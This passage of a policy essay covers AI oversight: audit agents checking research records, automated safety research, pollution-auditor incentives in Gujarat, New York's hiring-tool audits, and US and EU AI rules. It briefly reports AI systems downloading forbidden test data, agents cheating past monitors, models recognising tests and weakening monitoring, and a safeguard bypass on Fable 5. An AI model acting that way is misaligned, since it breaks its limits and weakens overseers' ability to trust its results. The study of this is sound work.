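The difference is large, but each group had only four people. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the record, because the same group had both. The other 19 problems this group reported could have been false alarms or real errors that nobody had planted. People still had to judge what the audit agent told them. After it flagged an error, one participant challenged the claim by pointing to evidence in a figure, and the agent withdrew it.

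Queen and colleagues also tested AI auditors without human help. They took 50 claims from the end of a project and altered half of them to make the results look better. They scored the auditors by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that the auditor flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The best auditor scored 0.965 with the research record and 0.268 with the report alone.

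Half of the claims in that test were false, so a high score does not mean nearly every warning would be right in ordinary use. Suppose an auditor catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of true ones. If a project makes 1,000 claims and 10 are false, the auditor flags about 10 false claims and 40 true ones. Only one warning in five is correct, but a scientist can check the 50 flagged claims much more easily than all 1,000.

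The auditors' performance also depended on the quality of the record. They did worse on records from two other research systems, where the evidence was harder to find. In one case, all three missed that a report had dropped a warning about its method, because the evidence was spread across separate experiments. This supports Passi and Singh's argument that oversight depends on what agent builders choose to record.

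Audit agents also found problems that nobody had planted. One traced a suspicious result to an earlier round in which the system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. Because the system had saved its state after each round, the researchers could return to the point before the download, strengthen the restrictions and continue. In a genetics project, an audit revealed that the system had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters. In both cases, the saved record also gave people a practical way to repair the work.

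### Automated safety research

AI agents might also make other models need less correction. Chen and colleagues studied ten failures that researchers can measure with existing tests, including deception, flattery, and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents searched for ways to retrain a small model:

1. An agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results.
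2. An AI monitor checked the code against the rules, and another checked that the paper described it accurately.
3. The agent trained the model for about half an hour.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests and checked that it had not become worse at general tasks.
5. The agents shared the result and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score was a geometric mean, which falls sharply if one test goes badly. This kept agents from neglecting a difficult test. With two tests, for example, a method that closed 81% of the gap to a perfect score on one and 1% on the other would score 9%, compared with 41% under an ordinary average.

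The top method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked towards only one safety test, the improvement did not generalise, so the agents' success depended on people choosing a good range of tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which monitors detected cheating, but any cheating the monitors missed would still be in the results.

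AI does much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals, for 92 pairs in which experienced researchers clearly preferred one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing, which would give 50%. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

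The task is hard partly because experts often disagree. Their estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised it to 77% by adding discussion and keeping only pairs with strong confidence and a clear difference in scores. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, objected that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models were run at low effort without web search. More time might change the results for both the experts and the models. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

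These results are consistent with Sherburn's finding that the best AI can outperform experts at designing experiments. Sherburn, like Chen and colleagues, gave the models a fixed problem and a score to improve, while TASTE tested judgment about which problem or approach deserved attention. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the pseudonymous writer frmsaul (2026) argues that people can delegate tasks with an easily verified score even to AI they do not trust. People would still have to decide which scores matter and whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models. For the bank, AI could search for ways to reduce a measured difference in loan refusals between men and women. Letting the AI decide which measure of fairness to use would be riskier.

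### From the laboratory to deployed systems

Some recent models recognise tests more often and can weaken monitoring, so good test results are less reliable evidence of how a model will behave in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in some settings.

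Scalable oversight also has little public record outside the laboratory. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no known documented case of a frontier developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Developers apply other technical controls to running agents, and outside reviewers have begun to test companies' monitoring. But the paper adds that nobody has demonstrated a complete argument that such controls make it safe to deploy a powerful model that may be misaligned.

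The experiments mostly address the first of the four tests, whether overseers can see a failure. They show that AI can help with this, especially when it has access to good records, but they don't show whether the help lasts. A bank that already plants errors to check its officers could do this every month and let the officers use their AI tools. If the officers caught fewer errors after the bank upgraded its agent, the bank would know that its oversight had not kept up.

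## Field evidence on auditors and audit rules

Better tools can help an auditor find a fault, but they don't give the auditor a reason to report it. Suppose the bank hires an outside firm to check its lending AI for bias. The firm wants to be hired again next year, and a critical report could make that less likely. The effect of an audit therefore depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone checks the auditor's work. The best evidence on these questions comes from an experiment with factories in India.

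### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that submitted no report could be closed.

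Few people trusted the audit reports. Auditors, plants and the regulator all said so when Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues began the two-year experiment with the regulator described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but the visits and laboratory tests for a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

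The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
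4. In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of auditors about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases. The back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range. If plants had been aiming to stay just under the limit, the back-checks would have clustered there too. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were inventing readings.

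The new system cut the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limits from about 29% to about 5% across all pollutants. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39% of plants just inside the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the rules and not from more honest firms joining the scheme.

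Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between readings). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

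How the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. When its inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from an honest report.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of it, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine. They can't say how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had a separate effect, but it started at the same time for every plant in the reformed group. The experiment lasted only two years, and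 auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people checking them.

The reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, against benefits tentatively estimated at $7,300. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but introduced them only in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence the choice.

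### When a lenient report pays

A hypothetical example shows why the four changes work better together. Suppose a lenient report on the bank's lending AI would earn the auditor $50,000 in repeat business, but a back-check would expose the report as false and bring a $200,000 penalty. With a 5% chance of a back-check, the expected penalty is $10,000, so an auditor who cares only about money will write the lenient report. With a 30% chance, the expected penalty is $60,000, so the same auditor will report honestly.

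More generally, a lenient report is a bad bet for the auditor if

p × d × F > G

where p is the chance of a back-check, d is the chance that a back-check exposes a false report, F is the penalty and G is the gain from leniency.

| Hypothetical case | Gain from leniency (G) | Chance of a back-check (p) | Chance it exposes the falsehood (d) | Expected penalty | Does leniency pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
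| Few back-checks | $50,000 | 5% | 100% | $10,000 | Yes |
| Gujarat's rate of back-checks | $50,000 | 20% | 100% | $40,000 | Yes |
| More back-checks | $50,000 | 30% | 100% | $60,000 | No |
| More back-checks, but less reliable | $50,000 | 30% | 50% | $30,000 | Yes |
| Few back-checks, auditor assigned at random | $5,000 | 5% | 100% | $10,000 | No |

In the last case, the bank can't reward the auditor with more work, so the auditor's only gain from a false report is the $5,000 saved by skipping some of the tests. Random assignment makes a few back-checks as effective as many would be without it. Some back-checks are still needed, because without them the auditor could skip the tests or take a bribe.

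The fourth case matters most for AI. A second measurement of a chimney's emissions usually shows whether the first was false, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether an AI system is safe. A back-check is therefore less likely to expose a lenient report, and a large penalty is harder to justify.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tools. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

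The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. For example, if a tool recommends 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7 (35 divided by 50). In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. Other discrimination laws still apply.

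The city's rules also leave much of the audit method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors must work out for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from another company, so the auditors they hire usually can't examine the training data or the software's inner workings.

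*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have posted an audit where the students did not find it. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software but, because they use it differently, only one will need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said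 the law did not apply to them.

*Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The definition also gives employers a reason to say that a person makes the decision. If a recruiter nominally gives the tool's score the same weight as an interview, the law may not cover the tool, even if the recruiter nearly always follows the score. This is another way a human reviewer can provide cover for a flawed system, as Green warned.

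Surprisingly few of the impact ratios in the published audits, 9 of 386, were below 0.8. Yet *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that, according to people in the auditing industry, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit providers also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

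Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. The penalty for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Even an accurate audit can mislead the public if the employer decides whether to publish it. Gujarat avoided this problem because the audit reports went to the regulator.

The law did change some behaviour. One employer said it had complied by no longer using automated tools for jobs in New York. But nobody can tell from the published audits whether discrimination has fallen, and few large companies appear to publish them. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024 and found them for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

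In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the agency. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes one caller who was told to complain to the employer.

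The agency had also examined published audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditors' independence. This suggests that the agency's review missed a great deal. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so they provide little evidence about those that hadn't.

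The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. This is a serious weakness, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that an employer used an automated tool, let alone that the tool needed an audit.

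### Assurance levels for frontier developers

A bias audit under Local Law 144 compares selection rates for one tool. Auditing a frontier developer is much harder because the developer has many models, some used only internally, and much of the relevant information is secret. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels that show how much confidence an audit deserves.

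| Level | Duration | Access | What it can establish | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a system, and some private information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safety policies | Undisclosed systems; practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the system's inner workings, internal records, and interviews with staff | Whether the company followed its policies in the areas examined; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not examined; sophisticated fraud |
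| 3. High | Several years | The full inner workings of all models, training data, and any relevant decision or employee | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

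For example, a level 1 auditor might test a model for three weeks and report no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That result is useful, but it doesn't cover the company's other models. The auditor also has to take most of the company's statements on trust. At level 2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether managers followed the approval process before releasing the model.

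Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Only level 1 was achievable in January 2026, but they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

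They want auditors to examine the whole company because a narrower audit can be accurate but misleading. A developer may protect its public chatbot well but store the underlying model carelessly. An auditor who tested only the chatbot would miss the danger that someone could steal the model and run it without the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, takes a narrower view of third-party assessment.

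Audits also go out of date. A developer can change a model, its instructions or its safeguards within days of an audit, and a yearly audit like New York's could leave the change unexamined for months. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change. They would review things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year and use automated monitoring for the system's behaviour.

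### Independence, access and capacity

The assurance levels mostly describe what an auditor can see, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that the auditor's incentives to report it deserve equally careful attention.

| | Gujarat experiment | New York's law | Frontier developers, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs an audit? | Highly polluting plants | Employers whose tools meet the legal definition | Mostly voluntary |
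| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The employer | Usually the developer |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The employer | Developers and charitable donors |
| Who rechecks the work? | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | The city agency, occasionally | No regular system |
| Who receives the results? | The regulator | The public, if the employer publishes them | Depends on the contract |

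Brundage and colleagues say auditors' fees should never depend on their findings, but add that an auditor may still fear losing future work. At level 3, the money would have to come from someone other than the audited company, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one of these over the others, because there is little evidence on how well they work. At level 1, where most auditing would start, the independence requirements are lighter.

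An auditor who takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access to its models. Most developers can choose whether to let outsiders examine their unreleased models, so an auditor who publishes harsh findings may not get access to the next one. In the earlier formula, continued access is part of the gain from leniency, and paying auditors from a central pool would not remove that part. A legal right of access would help, and so would random assignment if developers could not refuse the auditor they were given.

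Outside reviewers can change a developer's practices when the developer cooperates. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI widened the monitoring's coverage. But a developer with more to hide would be less likely to allow such a review.

Random assignment needs enough suitable auditors. The Gujarat experiment could draw on dozens of certified firms that did similar work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI in January 2026. Many evaluation organisations specialise, for example in biological risks or in whether models deceive people, so they often can't replace one another. Having few clients could also threaten auditors' independence. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat if it provides more than 10% or 15%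 of an auditor's fees. A firm whose only clients were five developers paying equal amounts would get 20% of its fees from each.

Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in industries where it takes time to understand a client. For frontier AI, a public body could assign a developer a lead auditor at random for a term of several years and let that auditor hire specialists. A longer term would make better use of scarce expertise, but it would also give the auditor and developer more time to become friendly, so back-checks would matter more.

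Back-checks might be affordable. If ten developers each had a $1 million audit and a second team fully repeated two of the audits, chosen at random, the extra cost would average $200,000 per developer. Developers would have to keep the audited version of the model and the audit records so that the second team could use them. Brundage and colleagues also propose an independent body that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. New York's experience suggests that such a body would need technical staff and the power to look for problems without waiting for a complaint.

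### California's auditor laws

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. They set rules for auditors' independence but don't require any AI company to undergo an audit.

Independence rules can make an audit more trustworthy, but they don't compel a company to commission one. In Gujarat, plants that failed to submit an audit report could lose their water and electricity, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a typical year, often because they said they were exempt. A purely voluntary system is likely to miss more companies, and those that stay out may be the ones that most need an audit.

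Companies might still volunteer if an audit brought them customers, cheaper insurance or protection from lawsuits, as Ball proposes. But a company that commissioned several audits could publish only the most favourable one, unless it had to disclose them all. Voluntary audits would then reveal more about companies already confident of passing than about the rest of the industry.

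## The record of AI laws and company safety commitments

A government can enact an AI law years before companies must follow it, and more years can pass before anyone enforces it. California's laws on auditors do not require audits, New York's RAISE Act does not apply until January 2027, and the European Union has postponed most of its rules on human oversight. It helps to check separately whether each measure has been enacted, is in force, and has been enforced.

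### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, so the bank's lending AI is high-risk.

Article 14 of the Act applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that overseers can:

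- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

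Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. A bank that builds its own system also has the provider's duties, as the National Law Review points out.

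These articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The bank's officers could have the right training and authority and still miss most of the AI's mistakes, as many participants in experiments did. The articles also don't prohibit the bank from paying officers by the number of files they close.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. For most listed uses, including lending, hiring and education, the provider does this itself. It compares its quality controls and technical documents with the Act's requirements and signs a declaration. An outside testing organisation has to take part in two main situations:

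- The system uses biometric data, such as faces, and the provider has not fully followed official technical standards, or no such standards exist.
- The AI is part of a product, such as many medical devices, that already needs an outside check under product safety law.

So no outsider has to examine the lending AI before the bank uses it. This is a weaker check than Gujarat's old system, in which plants at least had to hire an auditor. National authorities can, however, inspect the lending AI later.

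The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate its safety, run adversarial tests, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models.

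### The deferral of the high-risk rules

Most high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July, Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring. It also moved the date for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review says that the core duties have not changed.

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what "effective" oversight required. All providers of biometric systems would also have needed outside assessments, whether or not there were enough qualified organisations to do them.

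Digital rights groups opposed the wider package of changes as a retreat from fundamental rights. The delay leaves people such as the nurse without the Act's protection for another 16 months and disadvantages companies that paid to prepare on time. The Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider that launches a lending system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years.

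Both sides have a point. If governments don't use the extra time to put standards and inspectors in place by late 2027, the case for another delay will be as strong as it was for this one.

The EU AI Act has little enforcement history. Eight of its nine bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, had just over 125 staff in 2025, and they also worked on research and industrial policy. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities.

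### Federal orders in the United States

Congress has not enacted a safety law for frontier AI, but the federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a larger bill. A second attempt to limit them, in a defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

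President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports opposition from the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia. The order did not repeal any state laws, so companies still had to comply with them.

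The Trump administration became more interested in oversight after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit software flaws unusually quickly. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order inviting developers to let the government test their most capable models in a window of up to 90 days before release. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation partly to a call from the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Critics feared that the voluntary review would become a licensing requirement and slow American companies down.

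The version that Trump signed on 2 June cut the window to 30 days. Under a clause quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Security agencies set the tests, which are classified. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center asks what happens if testers haven't finished within the 30 days, or if they and the developer disagree. The developer could apparently release the model anyway. One of the agencies responsible, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff.

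The public learns less about government testing than it used to. Officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government put the June order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. In May, the department had also deleted an announcement that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit models for testing, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

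By November, the centre had a new name, CAISSI, but no permanent director and still no public reports. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Some thought this could bring the centre more influence and money, while others feared politicians would soften its findings. Outsiders can't tell which has happened if the centre publishes nothing.

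### The Fable restriction

Ten days after the June order ruled out mandatory licensing, the government restricted a model already on sale. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards to limit its hacking abilities. Amazon told the government it had found a way around the safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also says that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

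The government let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models.

The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model within hours, far faster than a lawsuit or a loss of customers could. Anthropic had strong reasons to comply, and it negotiated changes in less than three weeks. The intervention did well on the second and third of the four tests (acting in time and having reason to act).

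The restriction did worse on the first test, because the government relied on a tip from another company and published no evidence that others could check. If Anthropic was right that rival models had the same weakness, restricting only Anthropic's would have done little to stop attackers. If the government had found something worse, other developers needed to know what to look for. The government was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which the Brennan Center notes raised questions about the motive. The administration's allies denied any connection.

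The legal basis was uncertain too. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay in the Harvard Law Review expressed doubt that giving someone access to a model counts as an export under the rules the department seemed to be using. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods.

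The restriction also affected companies that had received no such order. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol first to a small group of partners that the administration had approved. Without standing rules, developers can't know which results will lead the government to intervene, so they may be too cautious with one model and not cautious enough with another. The arrangement also lasts only as long as the officials who run it remain interested.

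### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American safety law that frontier developers already have to follow. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

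Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't require an outside audit, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions.

California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break the promises in its published safety framework. In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had done so by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply, because the model lacked the long-range autonomy that would trigger it, and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The case shows that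 outsiders can use a published framework to challenge a company, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks or promise less.

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 to developers of a similar size. Its usual deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring safety audits.

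### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would create federal rules for the same risks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The bill divides developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Threshold | Main added duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
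| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
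| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety continuously and report at least every six months |

Critical incidents include the theft of a model, loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a developer with poor monitoring may never have to report one.

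The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier decides a more important question, whether the framework is good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable experts could disagree widely about that, so a lenient verifier would be hard to expose.

The bill addresses some of the problems in Gujarat and New York. Auditors' fees couldn't depend on their findings, and verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide a bad one. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, unless later regulations prevented this.

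The bill would also replace improvised orders like the Fable restriction with a set procedure. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. This procedure would have allowed an 18-day suspension of Fable, but the Secretary would have had to explain how the weakness could contribute to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

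Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has been the most disputed part of the plan. A June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that this would turn the minimum protections states had created into a federal maximum (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The narrower July bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but would still let them regulate how people use AI.

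The bill had not reached a House vote when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan is now reworking it to override only weaker state laws and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they will need some Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster or override a veto.

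### Voluntary commitments and how companies score

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls, a team to test those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as CBS News reports in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord has no legal force, and the government has not said how it will monitor compliance. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

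In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its models well but kept its methods secret would also have scored zero, so these results are stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security.

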